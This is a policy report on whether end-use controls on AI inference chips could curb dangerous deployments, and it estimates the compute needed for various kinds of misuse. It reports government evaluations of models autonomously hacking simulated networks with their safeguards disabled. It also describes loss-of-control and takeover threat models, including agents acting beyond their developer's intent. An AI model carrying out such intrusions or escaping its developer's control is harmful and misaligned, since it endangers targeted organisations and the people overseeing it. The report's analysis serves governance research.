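# Could end-use controls on inference hardware limit dangerous AI in deployment?

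## What is inference hardware, and what is an end-use control?

Inference hardware consists of the chips that run trained AI models. An end-use control is a rule that restricts a product according to what someone will do with it. Governments have used such rules for decades, mainly to keep ordinary industrial goods out of weapons programmes. Applying them to AI chips is newer, and how well they could work depends as much on how the chips run models as on the wording of the law.

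To train a model, developers run large amounts of data through it and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its output is good. Inference is running the finished model to compute a reply to a question or task. Training takes weeks, while users expect a reply within seconds (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Developers also train each model more or less once, but its owner can then run many copies of it at the same time.

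The boundary between training and inference is not entirely clear. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes computing used to run a model for outside users from computing used to run it within a laboratory's own training programme, for instance to generate training data for the next model. The chip can perform much the same calculations in both cases.

The chips are mostly accelerators, which are built for the arithmetic that AI requires. Common kinds are graphics processors (GPUs), which were first made for drawing images, and Google's Tensor Processing Units. A server is a computer that sits in a rack and holds several accelerators. A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power, cooling and cabling they need. Many people who use accelerators rent them from cloud companies over the internet instead of owning them.

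Ma and Patterson of Google observe that companies use the same two families of chips, GPUs and Tensor Processing Units, for both training and inference, and that nobody had yet designed either kind solely for running language models. So "inference hardware" describes a use of chips more than a type of chip. A rule aimed at inference will usually also affect training, unless a technical threshold can separate the two.

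### One request through a model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The operator has already loaded the model's weights into memory next to the accelerators. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the work then goes through two phases.

In the first phase, called prefill, the chips process every token of the prompt at once. This requires many multiplications that can run in parallel, so prefill is usually limited by how fast the chips can calculate. It produces the first token of the answer and a store of intermediate results, called the key-value cache, so the chips do not have to reprocess the whole text at each later step.

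The second phase, decode, produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token the accelerator has to fetch weights from memory, use them once and then fetch them again for the next. The arithmetic units sit idle for much of this time, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). What limits the speed is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data from its memory. For a single user the ceiling is roughly:

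tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

A model with 40 billion weights at one byte each takes up 40 gigabytes, all of which the chip must read for every token. By Ma and Patterson's ballpark figures, one stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the expensive kind that sits beside a data-centre accelerator, holds 48 gigabytes and delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second. That allows at most about 41 tokens a second, faster than most people read. A 64-gigabyte module of ordinary computer memory delivers 51 gigabytes a second, which allows a little over one token a second. The model's answers are equally good on both, but it runs about thirty times slower on the cheap memory.

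In practice, operators group many users' requests into a batch, so the chip fetches the weights once for all of them, but it still has to read a separate cache for each user. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a few parts of the model work on any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 256 such parts. The design reduces how much the chip reads per token, but the whole model still has to fit in memory, and the largest models need several accelerators that constantly exchange small messages. Data centres often run prefill and decode on separate machines, but a personal computer built for AI usually has to do both, as *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for such a computer, explains.

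Reasoning models generate a long series of intermediate "thoughts" before the visible answer, and each token in that series requires another decode step. This is a form of inference scaling, which means getting better results from a model by using more computation on each task while it runs. The hardware available at run time therefore determines how many copies of a model someone can run, how fast they run, and to some extent how good their answers are.

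### Three ways to restrict a good

Export law deals largely with dual-use goods, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines as items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses. A government can decide which sales of these goods to stop based on what the product is, who gets it or what it will be used for.

A list-based control applies to specific products. The EU regulation requires an authorisation to export anything listed in its Annex I, and the United States has a similar Commerce Control List, which includes some aircraft navigation systems. The exporter compares the product's specifications with the entry on the list. That makes the rule fairly easy to apply, but officials have to know in advance which products matter and keep revising the list as technology improves.

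An end-user control depends on who receives the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls, gave an example in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). An exporter of advanced AI chips needs a licence if the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China, in another country under a US arms embargo or in Macau. This applies wherever the buyer is located and whatever it plans to do with the chips, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany needs a licence.

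An end-use control restricts an item according to what it will be used for. BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires exporters to get a licence for a range of goods if they know that the goods are intended, even in part, for a military end use in China or any of four other countries. That test alone would not require a licence to send the same goods to a civilian hospital in the same city.

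Actual rules tend to mix types of control. The section on military end uses also covers military end users, and the guidance on Chinese-owned buyers applies only to chips already on the list. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the US rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 as an end-use control, but the rule covers listed chips and its application depends on where the data centre's customers have their headquarters.

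### Why so much turns on what the exporter knows

End-use rules exist because lists cannot cover everything useful for making weapons. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a speech by a Commerce Department export official, recounts how the United States adopted them. In the 1970s the government had one of the broadest control systems in the world but could not stop weapons programmes from using common goods that needed no licence. In the early 1980s it began to restrict any item going to a nuclear end use. Then, before and during the Gulf War, officials discovered that Iraq had been making chemical and biological weapons and missiles with low-level dual-use items.

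As the Cold War ended, Washington was shortening its export control lists rather than adding common goods to them. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. By then, over 95 percent of US exports were goods outside the Commerce Control List. The "catch-all" control was a compromise. It generally lets common goods be exported without a licence, but requires one when a particular shipment is bound for a weapons programme. The UK government's *UK strategic export controls* uses "catch-all" and "end-use" as names for the same power.

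A customs officer can inspect a product, such as a pump, and identify it, but can't see what it will be used for. The seller has more evidence of the buyer's purpose, including who placed the order, what they asked about, and how they paid. Catch-all rules therefore put the duty on the exporter, and the law has to settle how much an exporter must know before the duty applies.

Under US export rules, BIS defines "knowledge" to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about, so knowledge doesn't require certainty. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of facts or wilful avoidance of them. The definition is meant to cover wilful blindness. According to a post on NYU's compliance and enforcement site, this wording in the export rules dates from 1996, and the same test appears in US anti-bribery law from 1988, where it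 covers companies that pay bribes through agents and choose not to ask about them.

A government can also create the knowledge itself. Nilsson recalls that when exporters complained they did not know which buyers concerned US officials, the government set up a process to inform them by letter or public notice. An exporter who has been informed this way can no longer claim not to have known. Similarly, under the EU regulation, an exporter needs an authorisation if the authorities have told them of a forbidden use. An exporter who is aware of such a use without being told must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require an authorisation. Member states may extend the authorisation requirement to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion.

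Under this standard, an exporter generally has no duty to investigate and may take the customer's word unless there is a warning sign, or "red flag." BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its "know your customer" guidance, lists examples, such as a buyer who turns down routine installation or offers cash for something very expensive. An exporter who sees a red flag must look into it, and exporters cannot protect themselves by avoiding awkward facts.

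Nilsson's example of a red flag was a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer, which a bakery does not need. But a cloud company ordering ten thousand accelerators looks normal, and the company itself may not know what its customers will run on them. The US rule on military end use depends on what the exporter knows at the time of export or transfer, but a server can switch from drafting insurance letters to writing malicious code from one request to the next. Factories can also change what they make with a machine tool, but they do so much less often.

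### Four dangerous deployments

In this report, a dangerous deployed capability is a trained model, however it was made, together with enough hardware to run it for a seriously harmful purpose or with a seriously harmful result. The size of the deployment matters for hardware controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI hardware is promising to govern because large deployments often take thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. The paper would exclude small-scale computing from such controls entirely, though it concedes that small-scale uses could pose major risks and probably need other remedies. Four cases cover most of the range of dangerous deployments.

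The smallest-scale danger is one person or a small gang misusing a model, perhaps to write malicious software, run a fraud or get help with a biological weapon. They might use a home computer or a rented account, and may need only a handful of good answers.

A criminal or state-backed group might instead run sustained operations, such as trying to break into hundreds of companies over several months or keeping up a propaganda campaign in a dozen languages. The harm from such operations grows with their volume, and the group needs to run models day after day on hardware it owns, rents or steals.

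An even larger user is a state that deploys AI across its military and intelligence services to sift intercepted messages, pick out targets or plan operations. Such a state can build its own data centres, buy hardware through front companies and perhaps make its own chips. It can also refuse to let inspectors in.

In the last case, a developer uses its own chips to run very many AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The danger may come from what the company wants the agents to do, or from agents doing things that nobody at the company intended. This case fits export law worst, because if the chips never leave the country and the developer is its own customer, there is no export to license. A control on use would then have to come from domestic law.

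### What a control could aim at

The question is whether a rule based on the purpose for which someone buys, rents or runs AI chips could reduce the harm in any of these cases, and whether it would add anything to rules based on lists and users. The answer depends partly on what the rule is meant to achieve.

The most ambitious aim of an end-use control is denial, which means that the actor never gets the capability. A control might instead limit scale, leaving the actor with a working model but fewer or slower copies of it. It might only cause delay, which helps if defenders use the time, for example to fix software that an attacker would have exploited. Or it might make a deployment visible, so that officials know who is running large amounts of computing and where, even if they block none of it. Sastry and colleagues divide the field slightly differently, into visibility, allocation (influencing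 who builds which systems, and when) and enforcement. Several of the measures they discuss, such as an international registry of AI chips, would mainly serve visibility.

A control that fails at one of these aims may still succeed at another. Suppose a rule cuts an actor's hardware by nine tenths. The rule doesn't deny the actor the model, which still runs but produces only about a tenth as many tokens. That would hardly hinder a gang that needs one set of instructions, but an intelligence service that wants to read a whole country's messages would have to leave most of them unread or read them much more slowly.

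## How much computing does a dangerous deployment need?

If an actor loses nine tenths of its hardware, the effect depends on how it was using that hardware. Running more copies of a model, running them faster and getting better answers from them all draw on the same supply of tokens. If a cluster generates 100,000 tokens a second, its owner can run 2,000 copies of a model at 50 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 100. Letting each copy write ten times as many tokens before it answers may improve the answers, but the cluster will then complete only a tenth as many tasks.

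Speed matters most when there is a deadline. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a model that generates tokens faster can do more reasoning in the same time, which would help an intruder who has to finish before the security staff notice. Without a deadline, an actor with poor hardware can often wait. In the earlier example, the high-bandwidth memory allowed 41 tokens a second. At that speed, a task that needs ten million tokens of reasoning would take about three days. With the ordinary computer memory in the same example, it would take about three months.

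### Ord's argument about run-time costs

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has made the best-known argument about what inference scaling means for AI policy. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, started from reports that training models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, while OpenAI's o1 model kept improving as it spent longer on each problem. Ord suggested a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of spending, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

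effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference computing should perform about as well as one trained with 10^27. The extra inference computing is four orders of magnitude, and each is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of training computing, for a total of 2.8.

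Because the developer pays for training once while users pay for inference on every task, Ord infers that powerful models will arrive more gradually if progress comes from inference at deployment. A model that needs 100 times the computing per task can do only 1 percent as many tasks on the same chips. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord compared a human-level system that costs a dollar an hour with one that costs $10,000 an hour, which few people would use at first. Governments and safety researchers could study the expensive system before it became common. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that there might not be enough chips in the world for a superhuman model trying to take over to run the copies it needed.

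The same costs would fall on people who steal a model's weights or download open ones. They would get the weights for free but would still need chips to run them ("bring your own compute", as Ord put it). This is the most hopeful part of the argument for anyone who wants to control hardware, because it makes chips scarcer relative to models. But Ord's later report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds an important exception. Someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks, so they can afford to spend heavily on each one, and inference scaling gives them more models that are good enough to choose from.

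Ord also thinks inference scaling undermines rules based on how much computing a model's training used. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a California law uses 10^26. A model below the threshold could perform like one above it if its user uses enough computing at run time. Ord writes that these thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects." A threshold that also counted inference would depend on what the user was doing, so it would be much closer to an end-use control. Ord expects it to be harder to administer.

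Heavy use may not look unusual. A company that uses a million times the normal amount of inference on one problem needs about as much computing as a million ordinary requests, which a large provider handles anyway. Inference also needs less concentrated hardware than training does. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* therefore predicts that chip export controls, data-centre monitoring and know-your-customer checks, in which suppliers establish who their customers are, will become less effective at controlling the spread of AI. But Ord told 80,000 Hours that governments might still have some control if they knew where the chips were and cloud providers checked their customers.

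This changes if developers use the extra inference during training instead. A developer can let a model reason at great length, then train a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeat the process. Google DeepMind did something like this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The trained program reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched through thousands of possible moves and 3,055 without any search, at a time when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Much of the skill was now in the weights and no longer depended on run-time computing. Ord is unsure whether the method will work as well for language models. If it does, a stolen or downloaded model could be capable and need little computing to run, and the protection that Ord expects from high run-time computing needs would mostly disappear.

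### How much extra computing improves the answers

The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than test designers usually allow. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and they summarised their earlier work when it grew too long. The researchers tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five sets of problems outside cybersecurity.

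| Test | Subject | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks done by typing commands to a computer | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
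| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the budget for TerminalBench rose by less than half while HealthBench's rose more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Even so, a tenfold cut in tokens per task would evidently make the models somewhat less useful to a mathematician but hardly affect their usefulness to a doctor.

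Hacking is closer to mathematics, in that models often keep improving as they use more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also used results from 71 short hacking exercises, and all ten models that attempted them were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

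One reason may be that hackers find out quickly whether something has worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, but 8.3 when they did not. An attacker gets this feedback from the target, since a stolen password either opens the account or fails. Somebody planning a biological weapon can't check most of the plan on a computer. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord says that inference scaling is to some degree limited to skills whose results are easy to verify.

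Extra tokens also stop helping at some point. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy rose steadily with computing and then levelled off, early on school-level arithmetic and much later on competition mathematics. More computing did not help a model solve problems that were too hard for it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a similar pattern across earlier research, with sharply diminishing returns when models are measured by the length of the tasks they can complete, a metric from the evaluation group METR.

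On the rising part of the curve, accuracy tends to grow linearly with the logarithm of computing. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives this pattern from a mathematical model of reasoning. Going from one million tokens to ten million then adds about as many points as going from ten million to a hundred million. A hardware restriction must therefore be very large to reduce capability per task by much, and the actor can often avoid even that loss by attempting fewer tasks or taking longer. Which model the actor has matters much more. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving problems that older ones could not, and by solving them more reliably.

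### From chips to agents

The number of copies depends much more directly on hardware. The following estimate of how many AI agents a given amount of hardware could run is original to this report.

US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. One threshold in the current rules on AI chips is a combined 12,000,000 TPP across a group of chips. Dividing by eight gives 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a TPP of roughly 16,000, so about 750 of them would reach the threshold.

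A model needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter, meaning each weight that works on a given token. The number of agents is therefore:

tokens per second = peak operations per second × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters)

agents = tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per agent

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the operator achieves. Suppose the model has 50 billion active parameters and each agent generates 50 tokens a second. At 30 percent utilisation, the chips produce 4.5 million tokens a second, enough for 90,000 agents. At 5 percent, they produce 750,000 tokens a second, enough for 15,000 agents.

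The lower figure is more realistic for agents on long tasks, because each agent needs memory for its own key-value cache. If the cache takes 50 kilobytes per token, which is fairly compact, an agent working with 100,000 tokens of instructions, notes and results needs a 5-gigabyte cache. The 750 chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 60,000 gigabytes in total, which could hold the caches of 12,000 agents if the model itself took up no room.

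Memory bandwidth gives almost the same answer. If the chips read the whole 5-gigabyte cache for every new token, an agent at 50 tokens a second needs 250 gigabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so 750 of them could supply about 10,000 agents, again ignoring the weights. Batching requests does not ease this limit, because the agents cannot share a cache.

Long texts also add arithmetic that the simple formula leaves out. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a fuller count of the operations per token, which is twice the number of parameters plus 2 × layers × attention width × context length. In a model with 60 layers and an attention width of 7,000, the second term is 84 billion operations at a context of 100,000 tokens, nearly as many as the 100 billion for the parameters. Other factors reduce the computing hardware each agent needs. Agents spend part of their time waiting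 for programs to run or web pages to load, newer designs read only part of the cache, and many tasks need much less context. With 20,000 tokens of context per agent, both memory limits are five times higher.

750 chips might support between 10,000 and 90,000 agents, most likely towards the low end. The number of agents scales in proportion to the number of chips, so a rule that removes nine tenths of the chips removes about nine tenths of the agents.

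### The price of one intrusion

A large workforce of agents is a threat only if each one can do something dangerous. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help. The network had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

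*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, like an intruder who already had a foothold but no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but there were also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access. AISI regards the result as the minimum the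 models can do, but it doesn't establish how often they would succeed against a company that was defending itself.

Assuming an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, $168 buys 56 accelerator-hours, the equivalent of fewer than four chips running continuously for 15.4 hours. At $2 an hour, it would be between five and six chips.

An estimate based on price could overstate the hardware used, because what a customer pays may include the provider's profit and a share of its other costs. It could also be too low for an attacker, since a provider serves many customers each time it reads the weights, and someone running a private copy for a single attack could not. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 of the 80-gigabyte chips, or two ordinary servers with eight chips each. One server with newer chips, which have more memory, might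 be enough. Renting two servers for 15.4 hours at the assumed price would cost about $740. The attacker would need 16 chips rather than four, but those 16 are only about 2 percent of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, and they could work on several other targets at the same time.

Ord hoped that the first very capable systems would be too expensive for most people to misuse. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour in this test, far below the $10,000 an hour in Ord's example. At least in hacking, a frontier model is already cheaper than most skilled professionals. The remaining barrier for an outsider is that OpenAI holds the weights and decides who may use the model without its safeguards.

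### The falling price of a fixed capability

That barrier weakens when somebody releases a comparable open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers models up to June 2026, found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. None of the open models tested matched Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that the trend might not hold for the latest jumps in ability.

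The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 before it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Claude model, so its price isn't directly comparable. But on short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

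*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year at that rate.

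If the cost of the Zero Energy attack fell at the same rate, a year later it would be between $17 and $34. This extrapolation may not hold. Epoch AI points out that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, and that models below some size may not be able to act as capable agents. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the price would eventually reach a floor, though nobody knows where.

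The trend puts a rough time limit on what a hardware restriction can achieve. Suppose a rule cuts an actor's chips to a tenth. If the computing needed for a particular task falls tenfold a year, the actor can do as much of that task as before after 12 months. If it falls fivefold a year, this takes about 17 months. The actual delay should be somewhat longer, because part of the fall in price comes from newer chips, which the rule might keep out of reach, and because the actor has to wait for someone to release, leak or sell the better model. Other actors' models also improve during the delay, so an actor that is always a year behind may be able to do only the dangerous tasks that were possible a year earlier. This lag matters if defenders have used the year to prepare for those tasks.

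### Where computing is the limit

Computing power generally isn't the main limit for one person or a small gang. A fraud, a piece of malicious software or a break-in at one company takes at most one server for a day, and a patient user may manage on worse hardware. Some models even run on home computers. The gang is more likely to be limited by which model it can obtain, whether it can bypass the safeguards, and what it has to do away from the computer. Extra computing could still help with a hard biological question, which is Ord's exception, but only if the model is capable of answering it. Even then, the user needs so little computing in total that a cut in hardware would rarely stop them.

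Sustained operations need more computing, though perhaps less than one would expect. A group attacking 300 companies over three months might need ten attempts at each, since real networks have defenders. If each attempt cost as much as the median Zero Energy run, the 3,000 attempts would cost about $500,000. At the assumed rental price, that pays for 168,000 accelerator-hours, or 78 chips running day and night for the three months. Propaganda needs less computing. A million posts a day at 500 tokens each is about 5,800 tokens a second, which six of the chips in the earlier estimate could generate even at 5 percent utilisation.

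The need for computing would therefore hinder such a group but probably not stop it. A criminal gang might find it hard to rent 78 accelerators for three months without attracting attention, and with only eight it would have to drop most of its targets. A state-backed group could more easily pay. A control would have to cover quite small clusters to have any effect, since 78 accelerators reach about a tenth of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

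The amount of computing a state needs to use AI across its intelligence services depends heavily on how much reasoning the model does about each item. Suppose a country's people send two billion messages a day, averaging 100 tokens. To read them all, the 50-billion-parameter model must process 2.3 million tokens a second. Chips process input more efficiently than they generate output, so about 390 chips running at 30 percent utilisation would be enough. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each message, it must generate 23 million tokens a second, which takes about 23,000 chips at 5 percent utilisation.

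Here a shortage of hardware would clearly limit what the state could do, though it could adapt. With a tenth of the chips, it could still skim every message and reason only about the most suspicious tenth, or it could use a smaller model and accept more mistakes. Quality and coverage would suffer, and more so in a more ambitious programme.

The developer running many of its own agents depends most on computing. By the same estimate, 100,000 chips would run about two million agents at 5 percent utilisation. Ord quotes a similar figure from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected the chips that train a frontier model to be able to run "millions" of copies. A limit on chips would directly limit how many agents the developer could run and how much work they could do before anyone noticed a problem.

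*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers loss of control the default outcome once AI greatly surpasses people, and argues that governments should be able to halt dangerous deployments as well as training. It lists the cost of inference and the effects of inference scaling as questions that still need research. In a loss-of-control case, the hardware is at least large enough to find. But the developer already has the chips and uses them for ordinary business, so a limit would have to apply to how much of its own computing it may give to agents. A few agents with access to the right systems could also do serious damage while running on a single server.

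## Can a rule single out the chips that matter for inference?

Any limit on the hardware that runs deployed models must define that hardware. US rules have mostly defined AI chips by how fast they do arithmetic, which is a good guide to how well a chip trains models but a poor guide to how fast it generates text. Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, designed a chip for China that did arithmetic slowly enough to stay under the rules' limits but still generated text quickly.

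### Arithmetic speed and memory speed

A chip has one speed for doing arithmetic and another for reading memory, and the slower of the two sets the pace. Engineers express this with the "roofline" formula, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* uses to compare prefill and decode:

operations per second = the smaller of (peak operations per second) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

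Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. It must do about 590 operations for each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. Work that requires fewer operations per byte is memory-bound, and work that requires more is compute-bound.

Prefill normally does well over the number of operations per byte read from memory needed to use the H100's full arithmetic capacity. With a 2,000-token prompt and one-byte weights, the chip does about 4,000 operations per byte. In decode for a single user it does only two, so more than 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, found that memory bandwidth matters more in prefill too, though, when prompts are very short or very long.

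For one user, decode speed therefore can't exceed the chip's bandwidth divided by the bytes of active weights. A model with 50 gigabytes of active weights can generate at most 67 tokens a second on an H100. Nvidia's H20, a cut-down chip from the same generation, performs only 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, or 15 percent of the H100's 15,832. But the H20 reads 4 trillion bytes a second, so its limit for the same model is 80 tokens a second, about 20 percent higher than the H100's. Somala's *Ban the H20* gives the same 20 percent advantage for small batches.

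Real chips often fall well short of this limit. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed four Nvidia chips running models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for one user. In the main test, the L4, a modest data-centre chip, reached 81 percent of its limit and the H100 only 27 percent. This was partly because the host computer took time to issue instructions, which matters more when the chip is fast. On small models, bandwidth figures can therefore exaggerate the advantage of an expensive chip. The L4 produced a token every 17 milliseconds when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. The H100, which has 11 times the bandwidth, took 12 milliseconds with uncompressed weights.

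### When the H100 overtakes the H20

Batching can reverse the ranking. A chip reads the weights once for all the users in a batch but does the arithmetic separately for each one, so a large enough batch makes that work compute-bound, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains. With 8-bit weights, the H20 reaches that point at about 37 users, and adding more does not make it any faster. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users and keeps gaining until about 295, when it is 6.7 times as fast.

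The crossover comes at a larger batch size for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through 8 of its 256 specialised parts, so the average part handles only one thirty-second of the batch. For those parts, the H100 would overtake the H20 at about 1,400 users.

These figures don't account for reading each user's separate key-value cache, which is memory-bound at any batch size. The ranking therefore also depends on how much text each user's task involves. The table below shows this effect for the model from the earlier estimate of agents, which has 50 billion active parameters and 50 kilobytes of cache per token. It assumes very large batches and chips running at peak speed, and adds the time for the weights' arithmetic to the time for reading the cache.

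| Context per user | H100, milliseconds per token | H20, milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 20,000 tokens | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.54 | 1.59 |
| 200,000 tokens | 3.04 | 2.84 |

The H20 is much weaker than the H100 for bulk surveillance but nearly as good for running large numbers of agents. An intelligence service that wants a model to reason briefly about billions of short messages would need about five H20s to replace each H100. Somebody running agents on long tasks, each with 100,000 tokens of notes and results, could use almost the same number of either chip.

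### How the H20 passed the tests

The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022, when it banned chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100 (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). According to Somala, the first thresholds were based on arithmetic speed and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that the thresholds did not cover. The United States restricted the H800 in October 2023, after Chinese companies had stockpiled it.

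According to the law-firm blog Cleary Trade Watch, the main entry on the control list covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and this threshold catches small but advanced chips that a buyer could combine. The H20 has a TPP below 4,800 and an area of roughly 800 square millimetres, so its density is about 3. Nvidia said on its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had designed the chip specifically for the Chinese market.

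Neither of these measures counts memory. In December 2024 BIS added a control on HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which it said covered every stack then in production. The control restricted Chinese chipmakers' purchases of HBM sold separately, but Chinese cloud companies could still buy the H20, which had the same kind of memory permanently attached.

An end-use rule eventually closed this gap. The United States restricts exports of many chips, including some below the main thresholds, for use in a "supercomputer" in China. The rule defines a supercomputer by the amount of computing power within a given space. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated that about 2,700 H20s would qualify as one. Three Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about 1.3 million H20s. To stay within the rule, they would have had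 to spread the chips over almost 500 clusters.

On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip matching its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one, according to Nvidia's securities filing. The controls also covered AMD's MI308 (Fortune, 2025).

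The episode shows that an end-use rule can cover a product the list missed. But in practice the rule became another technical threshold, because officials named a chip and described its specifications instead of examining what each buyer was doing and blocking only the supercomputers.

Fortune (2025) reported that in late July the administration signalled it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce. Meanwhile, the market research firm TrendForce expected Nvidia to make another chip for China that used GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards, instead of HBM.

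A published rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), then included a limit on memory bandwidth. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second became eligible for case-by-case review for export to China, subject to conditions, instead of facing a presumption of denial. DRAM is the standard type of working memory, and HBM is a stacked form of it.

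### What the thresholds measure

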